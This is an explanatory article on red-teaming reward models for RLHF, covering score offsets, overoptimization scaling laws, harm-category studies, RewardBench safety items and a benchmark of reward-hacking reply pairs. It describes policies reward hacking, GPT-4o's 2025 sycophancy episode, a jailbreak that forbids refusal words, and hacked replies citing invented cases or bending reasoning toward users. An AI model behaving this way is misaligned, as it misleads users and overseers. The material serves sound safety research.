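# Red-teaming reward models: comparing harmful text with neutral text and searching for strings that reinforcement learning could exploit

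## Reward models and the proposal to red-team them

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, a score that estimates how good people would judge the reply to be. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which a language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. The score replaces a human judgment because training produces too many replies for people to judge each one.

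A reward model's score only approximates what people would say about a reply, and for some replies it is badly wrong. Those replies earn reward like any others, so reinforcement learning can end up producing more of them. Red-teaming a reward model means looking for these replies before reinforcement learning exploits them. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) proposed two tests: compare the scores of potentially harmful text with those of neutral text, and search for strings that get unexpectedly high or low scores. It is easy to run either test in a way that gives meaningless results, because the score means less than it appears to.

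### Learning a score from preference pairs

People find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to grade one reply on a scale. So annotators read a prompt with two replies and mark the better one, which gives a preference pair. Developers then add a reward head to an existing language model. This small final layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition November 2026) describes this design as the default. Most developers train on the preference data for only one pass, to avoid overfitting.

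No annotator ever writes down a score. The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that statisticians have used since 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and puts the chance that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If the strength is e^r, where r is the score, the rule becomes

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

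The function σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The same quantity appears in some papers as log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)). (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick print the exponent with the two scores swapped. Taken literally, that version would train a model to rank every pair backwards.)

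If the chosen reply scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability of the annotator's choice is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Had the annotator picked the other reply, the probability of that choice would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would have made a much larger correction. The size of the correction is proportional to one minus the probability of the annotator's choice, so pairs that the model already ranks confidently in the same order as the annotator hardly change it. At a gap of 6 points, the probability is 0.9975 and the correction is close to zero.

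This matters particularly for harmful text, because a vile reply paired with a decent one is easy to rank. The model soon learns to score the vile reply lower, and after that the data provide little information about how much lower its score should be. Similarly, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimated scores converge on the true reward, up to an additive constant, but that the bound on the error gets worse as the preference probability nears 0 or 1. The paper therefore recommends comparing replies that are fairly close in reward. A large score gap between harmful and neutral text is much better evidence that the model ranks them correctly than that the size of the gap is right.

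### What reinforcement learning does with the score

Once the reward model is finished, developers freeze it and train the policy to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In this case it is the average, over the policy's own replies, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), and it equals zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model. In practice, the reward for each reply is its score minus β times that difference in log-probability.

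*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Many other restraints have been tried and dropped, but Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this one in 2026.

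The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy keeps each reply's original probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. A little arithmetic shows how steep that is. Let β be 0.1, and let the reward model give some odd string 2 points more than a good answer. The string's odds against the good answer then rise by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. If the reference model wrote the good answer a hundred million times for every time it wrote the string, the ideal policy would write the string nearly five times as often as the answer.

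Actual training falls short of this ideal because it can only reinforce replies that the policy produces, which may never include a string that rare. But training can reach such a string gradually if somewhat odd replies also score a little too high. How much an error matters therefore depends both on its size and on whether replies with steadily rising scores lead to it.

### The 2023 proposal

Most of the paper by Lambert and colleagues is intellectual history. It traces the idea that preferences can be measured, from seventeenth-century logic through utility theory and control engineering to RLHF, and collects the doubtful assumptions made along the way. Its practical complaint is that finished chatbots get a lot of scrutiny, including public events where volunteers attack them, while the reward models behind them get almost none. The usual check was to hold back part of the preference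 data and count how often the reward model agreed with it. In the work they cite, agreement between people and reward models ranged from about 60 to 75 percent. Such a figure is an average over ordinary replies, so it doesn't show how the model scores kinds of text that are missing from the dataset.

Red-teaming a chatbot is laborious because testers must write prompts meant to draw out harmful behavior, read the replies, decide whether they are harmful, then revise the prompts and try again. This work can be divided by method of attack and by kind of harm. Red-teaming a reward model takes much less work because the tester supplies both the prompt and the reply, and the model outputs only a number. Testers use their judgement earlier, when they choose the texts, and a computer can then score thousands of them unattended.

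One proposed test compares the reward model's scores for potentially harmful documents or snippets with its scores for harmless ones. If the harmful text scores as high or higher, training on that reward would fail to discourage it and might encourage it. The other test searches for "sequences of text that produce unexpectedly high or low scores", because the policy may exploit them later. Unexpectedly high scores are the more obvious danger, but low ones also do damage because training steers the policy away from good replies that contain such a sequence.

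The paper suggests starting with RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset of prompts that can, but don't always, lead a language model to produce toxic continuations. The prompts alone are enough to test a model that generates text, but a reward model needs a finished reply to score, so the tester also has to supply continuations, both toxic and non-toxic. The proposal is one paragraph long and includes no experiment, no definition of "neutral" and no threshold for "unexpected".

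The paragraph's last point is that outsiders can't test a private reward model the way they can test a closed chatbot. Anyone can talk to the chatbot and may find an attack, even if the company shares nothing about its own testing. The company may also reuse the reward model to train its next chatbot, so an error could outlast the product in which users might have noticed it.

There is little public evidence on whether the leading laboratories now publish such tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The report has sections on how the models were trained, how their alignment was assessed and how their use inside the company is monitored. No heading in its table of contents mentions a test of a reward model. This is weak evidence, since a test could be described in one of those sections, in another document or in an unpublished file.

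### Why raw scores mislead across prompts

Suppose a tester follows the 2023 wording literally, scores a pile of harmful snippets and a pile of neutral ones, and compares the averages. The result may mean nothing at all. The loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Add a constant c to both and it cancels:

(r_chosen + c) − (r_rejected + c) = r_chosen − r_rejected.

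Every preference pair shares a prompt, so the constant can differ from one prompt to the next and every term of the loss stays exactly as it was. Here are two prompts whose scores differ by a constant of 10:

| | Harmless reply | Harmful reply | Difference | Probability that people prefer the harmless reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Prompt B | 12.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

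The reward model ranks both pairs correctly and with the same confidence, but the harmful reply to prompt B scores 8.5 points higher than the harmless reply to prompt A. A tester who put that gap into the logistic function would wrongly conclude that the model favors harm with a probability of 0.9998. The averages can also hide a real failure if the neutral texts happen to go with high-scoring prompts.

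Reinforcement learning does not expose these offsets either. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt, and they show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. In the exact solution for that policy, replacing r with r + f multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. No stage of the process therefore gives a developer an incentive to get the offsets right. In a real network the offsets are unlikely to be purely random, because all prompts share the same weights. They may reflect something sensible, such as how good the replies to a given kind of question usually are, but the loss does not guarantee this.

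Subtracting a neutral reply's score from a suspect reply's score on the same prompt cancels the constant. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference is the log odds that people would prefer the suspect reply to the neutral one. Snippets that come without a prompt need a shared one before their scores can be compared. Even then, bare text may be so unlike a normal exchange that the score is unreliable.

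Sometimes a suspect text has no natural partner, or the tester wants to combine results from hundreds of prompts. Then a z-score helps. Sample a batch of ordinary replies to the prompt from the starting policy, compute the average m and the standard deviation s of their scores, and express the suspect reply's score r as

z = (r − m) / s.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt shifts r and m equally and does not change s, so z stays the same. If ordinary replies to prompt A average 1.0 and those to prompt B average 11.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, then a reply to A that scores 2.5 has a z-score of 3, which is unusually high. A reply to B that scores 10.5 has a z-score of −1, slightly worse than usual, although its raw score is 8 points higher.

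Researchers have long made such adjustments. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that shifted rewards to average zero for every prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores by a constant so that the starting policy's replies averaged zero, which let them compare models. Each model's constant was the same for every prompt, however, so the differences between prompts remained.

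Dividing by s can make small score differences look large. On a prompt where all ordinary replies score nearly alike, s might be 0.1. A reply only 0.3 points above the average would then get a z-score of 3, even though the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer it to an average-scoring reply would be only 0.57. Reinforcement learning under a KL penalty responds to the raw gap divided by β, not to z. A careful test therefore reports both the z-score, which measures how unusual the score is, and the same-prompt difference, which indicates how strongly training would act on it.

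### Rare errors under optimization

A reward model could pass a comparison on every text its testers thought of and still fail on a few texts that nobody thought to test. Whether those failures matter depends on how hard someone optimizes against the model's score.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. A developer draws n replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A reward model might rank almost everything correctly but give its top score to one odd kind of reply, which the policy produces once in a thousand tries. This fault would barely lower the model's accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. But with the same reward model, the odd reply would win 1.6 percent of the time when n = 16 and 63 percent of the time when n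 = 1,000.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured what happens as this pressure grows. Their results come from GPT-3 models and predate ChatGPT, but later work still starts from them. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized policies against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

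The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell. The last stage, in which the gold reward falls as the proxy score rises, is called overoptimization. A policy is reward hacking when it raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and overoptimization is how this appears on a graph.

The curves turned out to be regular. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data. The gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed

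R(d) = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning, and
R(d) = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n.

The constant a reflects how fast optimization produces gains at first, and b how fast errors offset them. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is gone at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = a/2b and is gone at twice that distance. The paper notes that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test. The researchers chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then checked it against a run up to n = 60,000. The divergence for a given n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so that run extended the range from about 6 to about 10 units.

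Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward fell more slowly. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but it did not overoptimize more. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

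Ordinary noise in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent random error, both following a bell curve. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for errors that raise the score, so each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, only Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)) points of gold reward. With equal variances, that is half a point. Noise of this kind can slow the rise in gold reward but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to out-of-distribution text, meaning replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length past the point where it helps anyone. This is a strong argument for searching for adversarial strings, because held-out preference data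 can measure the noise but do not contain the text that causes the decline.

The same experiments cast doubt on the KL penalty as a solution. Changing its strength made no measurable difference to a policy's gold reward at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, much like ending the run early. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not correct the reward model's errors within that distance.

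Later studies have mostly confirmed the shape but differ on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so there is little reason to prefer the logarithm. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

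Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain the early rise and add a limit missing from the 2022 formulas. They treat the gold rewards of possible replies as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. (This σ is not the logistic function.) A standard inequality from information theory caps the gain from a divergence of K at K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K), the familiar square root. The number of preference pairs M imposes a separate cap that grows only with √(log M). Past a divergence of roughly log M, the data can't support any further gain. In the theory, the gold reward levels off there if the proxy is ideal, but with a real proxy it can fall, because the proxy is wrong about some of the replies it now selects.

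Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They measured each gain relative to the prompt's own average, which removes the per-prompt constant. The highest gold reward reached with the smallest proxy closely followed √(log M) (R² of 0.992), though log M fit nearly as well (0.990). The labels came from a model rather than people, and the optimization was best-of-n or an idealized reweighting of sampled replies rather than policy training. If the result carries over, adding ordinary data helps slowly, since going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about a tenth. A deliberate search for bad scores, whether by hand, by algorithm or by a policy trained for the purpose, might find faults that ten times as many ordinary comparisons would miss.

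The problem has affected a widely used product. In the lecture slides *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert reviews OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that the company released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later. The update had made the model endorse almost anything users told it, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. Part of the reward came from a model trained on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and during reinforcement learning that part overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in a trial preferred the new version. Expert testers said it felt off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Scoring flattering and sober replies to the same prompts with the click-based reward model might have shown its bias toward flattery before training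 began.

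## Scoring harmful text by category of harm

Anthropic published enough data for outsiders to attempt the first test without having the reward model. Its red-team dataset holds 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to get a chatbot to produce something harmful. Each conversation has a harmlessness score from a reward model, with lower scores meaning more harm. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) sorted these scores by kind of harm to see which kinds the reward model penalized least. The study is now dated, since its chatbots are from 2023, but anyone who followed the original proposal exactly would do much the same and run into the same trouble.

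Most conversations lasted one to four turns. The reward model scored each of the chatbot's turns based on the conversation up to that point, and the dataset records only each conversation's lowest score. The crowdworkers rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4, but they tagged only 742 conversations by topic. The researchers therefore ran a clustering program, which found 38 topics and left 11,365 conversations unassigned. They then matched the topics by hand to five areas of risk from Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 prompts that a responsible chatbot should decline. Where crowdworkers' tags existed, they agreed well with these categories for three areas and poorly for the other two, which the researchers dropped.

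The largest remaining area was malicious uses, such as theft, drugs and bombs, with 12,397 conversations. Discriminatory and hateful content had 9,907. Information hazards had only 1,713, all involving requests for somebody's address, phone number or similar details.

The scores also depended on which of four types of chatbot had written the replies. To limit that effect, the researchers kept only attacks with the top success rating, which left 3,498, 2,128 and 309 conversations. Information hazards had the highest average score, so the reward model apparently rated them the least harmful. The researchers could not run the reward model on new text, so they trained a regression model to predict its scores and applied it to 667 Do-Not-Answer prompts. Information hazards again scored as the least harmful.

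They then sent the same prompts to five chatbots. The chatbots refused or rebutted most prompts about malicious uses or hateful content, but GPT-4 answered 77 percent of the information-hazard prompts with some version of "I don't know." When the researchers added two standard jailbreaks (instructions for getting around a model's safety training), the three chatbots they tested complied most often with the information-hazard prompts. They inferred that reward models penalize leaks of personal data less than other harms, and that this makes chatbots easier to attack in that area.

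### What the averages mix together

The main comparison, between categories of harm, is invalid because the reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A request for a phone number and a request for a racist joke are different prompts, and training on pairs of responses to the same prompt doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. Keeping only successful attacks doesn't fix this. The reward model might penalize a leaked address heavily, relative to a refusal of the same request, and still give it a higher score than a racist joke.

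The regression model can't settle this, because it was trained on the same scores. It was also given only the prompts from Do-Not-Answer, without replies. Its output therefore estimates how conversations on a topic usually score, which combines the constant with the effect of what chatbots usually said on that topic. The test requires the part of the score that depends on the reply.

Recording the lowest score adds another distortion. If the scores of successive turns were independent draws from a bell curve, the lowest of four would fall, on average, about one standard deviation below a single draw. Topics with longer conversations would look more harmful for that reason alone, and the researchers made no correction for length. The mix of chatbots, on the other hand, probably doesn't explain the result. The two types whose replies scored as more harmful wrote 84 percent of the information-hazard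 conversations and about 68 percent of the others, which should have pushed the information-hazard scores down. (Those shares cover all attacks, and the mix among successful ones could differ.)

The chatbots' answers are also weak evidence. One prompt asks for the passport number of the user's stepbrother Jamal. The correct reply is "I don't know", which shows no leniency toward leaks. One jailbreak forbids words such as "cannot", "unable" and "unfortunately", which makes inventing a number easier than admitting ignorance. Harandizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the pattern comes from the reward models' training data or from filters that catch some kinds of attack better than others.

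The dataset would have supported a better comparison, which is to subtract the average score of successful attacks from that of failed ones within each topic. If the two groups contain similar prompts, the typical constant for the topic cancels, and the difference is roughly the penalty for complying with an attack. For information hazards, the dataset had 1,404 failed attacks to use.

### Regressing scores on features of the reply

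In *SEAL*, an AAAI conference paper, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) addressed the constant directly. They used Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has 160,800 preference pairs, and two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. The earlier model was trained on three datasets about answering questions, summarizing and following instructions. The later one was trained on those and the Anthropic data, so comparing the two shows what the Anthropic data changed.

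GPT-4 Turbo labelled every reply for 19 features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers call the other 17 "spoiler features": eloquence, tone, refusal, insults and so on. They then fitted

r(i, reply) = α_i + Σ β_f · (1 if the reply has feature f, otherwise 0) + error,

where i is the prompt. Each β is the number of points by which a feature raises the score while the other features stay the same, and the paper calls it the feature imprint. (Tone is the exception to the yes-or-no coding, with negative, neutral and positive levels.)

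The term α_i gives each prompt its own baseline, which absorbs the per-prompt constant. With two replies per prompt, the regression is equivalent to regressing the difference in their scores on the differences in their labels. A pair with identical labels does not affect the estimated coefficients.

| Feature of the reply | Before the Anthropic data | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
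| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| More positive tone, per level | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| Contains an insult | 0.11 (not significant) | −0.24 |
| Discriminatory | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Manipulative | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

In the left column, a reward model trained only on question answering, summaries and instructions gave lower scores to harmless replies and slightly higher scores to breaches of privacy. Training on the Anthropic data reversed both effects. It also left a penalty for coherence that was surely unintended, although this may be a side effect of including so many overlapping labels in one regression.

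Once each prompt has its own level, breaking privacy carries the largest penalty of any specific harm, the opposite of what Harandizadeh and colleagues inferred. The reward model here is different and much smaller, so this result doesn't refute theirs. Even for this model, the order isn't quite certain, because the specific penalties come on top of the 2.09 points that a reply loses when GPT-4 also labels it harmful, and GPT-4 may apply that general label more readily to some harms than to others. Discriminatory replies would lose more in total than breaches of privacy only if GPT-4 labelled them harmful about 42 percentage points more often. For sexually explicit replies, the gap would need to be 23 percentage points.

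The coefficients also suggest how style can offset harm. A harmless but unhelpful refusal leads a harmful but helpful reply by 2.09 + 0.61 − 1.08 = 1.62 points, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84 that people would prefer the refusal. If the harmful reply is also eloquent and cheerful while the refusal is plain and neutral in tone, the harmful reply gains 0.81 + 0.77 = 1.58 points, which almost eliminates the lead. This calculation uses averages and assumes that the effects of the features add up. The style labels are also unreliable. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller models label a sample, those models largely agreed with GPT-4 on harmlessness but hardly at all on tone and eloquence. Still, a style effect of this size is reason enough to control for style in any test of harm.

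### Disagreement with people and sensitivity to rewording

Revel and colleagues define a reward model's alignment resistance as the share of pairs in which it scores the rejected reply higher. Alignment resistance was 43 percent for the earlier model and 26 percent for the later one. After training, the later model newly agreed with the annotators on 26 percent of all pairs, newly disagreed on 8 percent, and still disagreed on 18 percent. It had trained on these pairs, so its alignment resistance is unlikely to be lower on new data.

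Many of the pairs counted as wrong may contain bad annotations, so 26 percent is not a reliable estimate of the model's error rate on harm. GPT-4's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness did not separate the two replies in 73 percent of pairs, and when the researchers read some pairs, they often could not tell the replies apart either. Where the labels did yield a preference, it matched the annotators' choice in 86 percent of the pairs that the reward model had right both before and after training, but in only 34 percent of those it had wrong both times. The labels are a poor check on harmful text, though, because the researchers' rule for turning them into a preference puts helpfulness first, so a helpful but harmful reply ranks above a harmless but unhelpful one.

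A third measure, alignment robustness, tests how well the reward model's preferences hold up when replies are reworded. The researchers told a small language model, Mistral 7B, to rewrite a random 1 percent of the pairs, changing only vocabulary and grammar and keeping the meaning and any toxic content. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74 to 71 percent. Of the features they examined, only tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch its preference to the rejected reply rose by about 12 percent when rewriting made the chosen reply less positive, and by about 10 percent when it made the rejected reply more positive. These effects are small for a single pair, but a policy in training can adopt a cheerful tone in every reply.

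Adding the constant to every score does distort another of the paper's measures, which describes how far training moved a pair. The researchers treat the pair's two scores as the coordinates of an arrow and compute the angle between the arrows before and after training. If the scores were 1 and 0 before training and 0 and 1 after it, the angle is 90 degrees. Adding 10 to all four scores changes no preference but shrinks the angle to about 5 degrees. The feature imprints on the scores themselves and the share of disagreements don't have this problem.

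### How the RewardBench safety items work

Public benchmarks avoid the constant because they only compare replies to the same prompt. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 3,000 prompts, each with one better and one worse reply. The safety section has 740 of them. In 490, the prompt asks for something dangerous or offensive, and the better reply refuses while the worse one complies. The other 250 come from XSTest, a collection of prompts that contain alarming words but deserve an answer, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would. For these prompts, the better reply answers and the worse one refuses.

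Those 250 prompts matter a great deal. A reward model that always scored refusals higher would get 490 of the 740 items right, or 66 percent, without any sense of what is harmful. The results by subset expose such a model at once:

| Percent correct | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer | Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
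| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 | 90.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 | 37.5 |

ArmoRM mostly tells the two kinds of prompt apart. Qwen tends to score refusals higher for both kinds, while UltraRM, which was trained for helpfulness, tends to score answers higher for both. On requests for dangerous text, UltraRM scored the harmful reply higher about four times in five, so using it alone as the reward for such prompts would train a policy to comply.

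*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by requiring the reward model to give the best of four replies the highest score, so guessing yields 25 percent instead of 50. Its 450 safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a chatbot should not comply, and each prompt has one reply that declines and three that comply. GPT-4o judged the replies against written rubrics, people checked every item, and the researchers left out categories on which opinions differ too much. Recent chatbots declined so reliably that the researchers had to collect bad replies from older or deliberately unsafe models, or use instructions that stopped a model from declining.

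Building items that way has two drawbacks. If the correct reply is always a refusal, a reward model that blindly favors refusals gets a perfect score, and the check that the XSTest prompts provided is lost. The bad replies may also be too easy to spot. In the benchmark's factuality section, reward models were worse at detecting mistakes a chatbot made on its own than mistakes it was instructed to make, and the same could well be true of harm. Some items are also debatable. In one, a user wants to make a tattoo gun at home, and the correct choice is a refusal that mentions infections and scarring. Many people would prefer the instructions with a warning.

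### High accuracy and unknown margins

By 2025, the safety items were close to solved. The best model overall in the RewardBench 2 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, got 96.7 percent of them right, and an older Skywork model got 96.9 percent. The lowest safety score among the 21 leading models was 88.1 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge. The items on following precise instructions were much harder, with a best score of 66.3 percent. Both benchmarks were still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* tested language-model judges on 1,763 items from RewardBench 2 and 2,984 from the original.

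A score of 96.7 percent on 450 items means that the harmful reply scored higher than the refusal on about 15 prompts. Accuracy doesn't measure how much higher. Two reward models could fail on the same 15 prompts, one by 0.1 points and the other by 3, and have the same accuracy. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the harmful reply against the refusal by e, or about 2.7, for the first model and by e^30, or about ten trillion, for the second. Accuracy also ignores the margin on correct items, so a harmful reply that trails by 0.01 points counts the same as one that trails by 10.

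Part of RewardBench 2 measures margins. Its 102 "ties" prompts each have many correct answers, such as the colors of the rainbow. A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among the right ones. This requires no arbitrary scale, because the gap is compared with harmless variation within the same prompt. The same rule would also work well for harmful text, but the ties prompts are all innocuous.

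A high score on the benchmark also does not guarantee good training. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the picks. But in reinforcement learning, reward models with overall scores from about 50 to 69 produced policies of nearly equal ability, averaging around 60 on nine tasks. A reward model that scored 72.9, but started from a different fine-tuned version of the policy's base model, raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. These tasks mostly measure ability rather than safety, so it is still unknown how well safety accuracy predicts a policy's behavior under training.

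### What a neutral baseline needs

Suppose, then, that a tester wants to know how strongly a reward model penalizes a harmful reply. The comparison text has to answer the same prompt, for the reasons already given. But "neutral" can mean two quite different things: a refusal, or an answer that engages with the request and does no harm. For the tattoo gun, the second might explain the risks and how to find a licensed artist. Treating the two as one baseline can hide a serious fault, as these invented scores show:

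| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Reward model B | 2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

Both models score the refusal 3 points above the harmful answer, so a test that used only refusals as the baseline would pass both. But model B scores the harmful answer above the harmless one, because it has learned to reward refusals without learning to penalize harm. If the policy rarely refuses this sort of prompt, reinforcement learning will mostly compare harmful answers with harmless ones, and model B's scores will favor the harmful ones. The tester should therefore report the gap between the harmful answer and the refusal separately from the gap between the harmful and harmless answers. For prompts that only look dangerous, the tester should also report the gap between the harmless answer and the refusal, and the answer should score higher.

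Refusals tend to be short and apologetic, while harmful instructions tend to be long, confident and well organized, so a raw difference in their scores is partly due to length and style. The simplest remedy is to write each reply in more than one version, such as a curt refusal and a long one that gives reasons, or a flat harmful answer and a warm one. If the ranking of harmful and harmless replies changes with the version, the reward model is responding to style. It also helps to have one source write all the replies, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. In tests of hateful content, the harmless reply should mention the same groups of people as the harmful one, since some reward models give low scores to text just for naming certain groups.

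A single neutral reply may happen to score oddly, so each baseline should contain several, which also supplies the spread needed for a z-score.

The tester can then compare these differences across categories of harm. A smaller penalty for leaked addresses than for racist jokes would still not prove a fault, because people may judge the particular leaks in the test less severely, especially if the addresses are made up. To establish a fault, the tester needs human judgments of the same pairs. If 95 percent of people prefer the refusal to the leak, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward gap of about 2.9 points. A reward model that shows a gap of 0.5 on that pair penalizes leaks too little, however it scores jokes. Gaps well above 2.9 are harder to interpret, because preference data barely constrain the size of large gaps.

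## Matched pairs of sound and reward-hacking replies

A reward model can overrate replies that contain no harmful text, such as ones that invent a source, skip a step or agree too readily with the user but look as good as a correct reply. Testers can test for this by writing two replies to the same prompt, one sound and one with a single fault, and seeing which scores higher. If the replies match in length and style, a wrong ranking suggests that the model missed the fault or rewarded it.

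*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the sound replies, drawing on text by language models and on existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound reply into a "hacked" one, keeping its length and structure but adding one fault. Three law students reviewed every pair under the attorneys' supervision. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test of how well models judge whether replies follow instructions.

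The researchers set aside 236 of the legal pairs to develop a repair and tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on the remaining 967 pairs. The table lists each model that scored the sound reply higher less than half the time, with its percentage. Where every model reached at least 50%, the table gives the lowest percentage.

| Pattern | What is wrong with the hacked reply | Models below 50 percent |
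|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites invented court cases | Skywork 0.6B (34), GRM 3B (44) |
| Legalese padding | Same conclusion in heavier legal language | None (lowest: Skywork 8B, 61) |
| Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support the point | Skywork 0.6B (46) |
| Missing elements | Omits one part of a legal test | InternLM2 1.8B (46) |
| Burden inversion | Reverses which side must prove its case | None (lowest: InternLM2 1.8B, 87) |
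| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning toward what the user wants | None (lowest: InternLM2 1.8B, 51) |
| Safety disclaimers | Gives legal disclaimers instead of an answer | None (lowest: InternLM2 1.8B, 64) |
| Hedge stripping | Presents likely conclusions as certain | GRM 3B (21), FsfairX 8B (40) |
| Neighbor drift | Answers a similar but different prompt | RM-Mistral 7B (45) |
| Instruction drift | Follows an altered instruction | Skywork 0.6B (43), InternLM2 1.8B (46) |
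| Confident errors | Fluent but factually wrong | None (lowest: RM-Mistral 7B, 62) |
| Subtle errors | Polished, with a real flaw | None (lowest: InternLM2 1.8B and GRM 3B, 88) |
| Crafted distractors | Engaging, but ignores the instruction | RM-Mistral 7B (43) |

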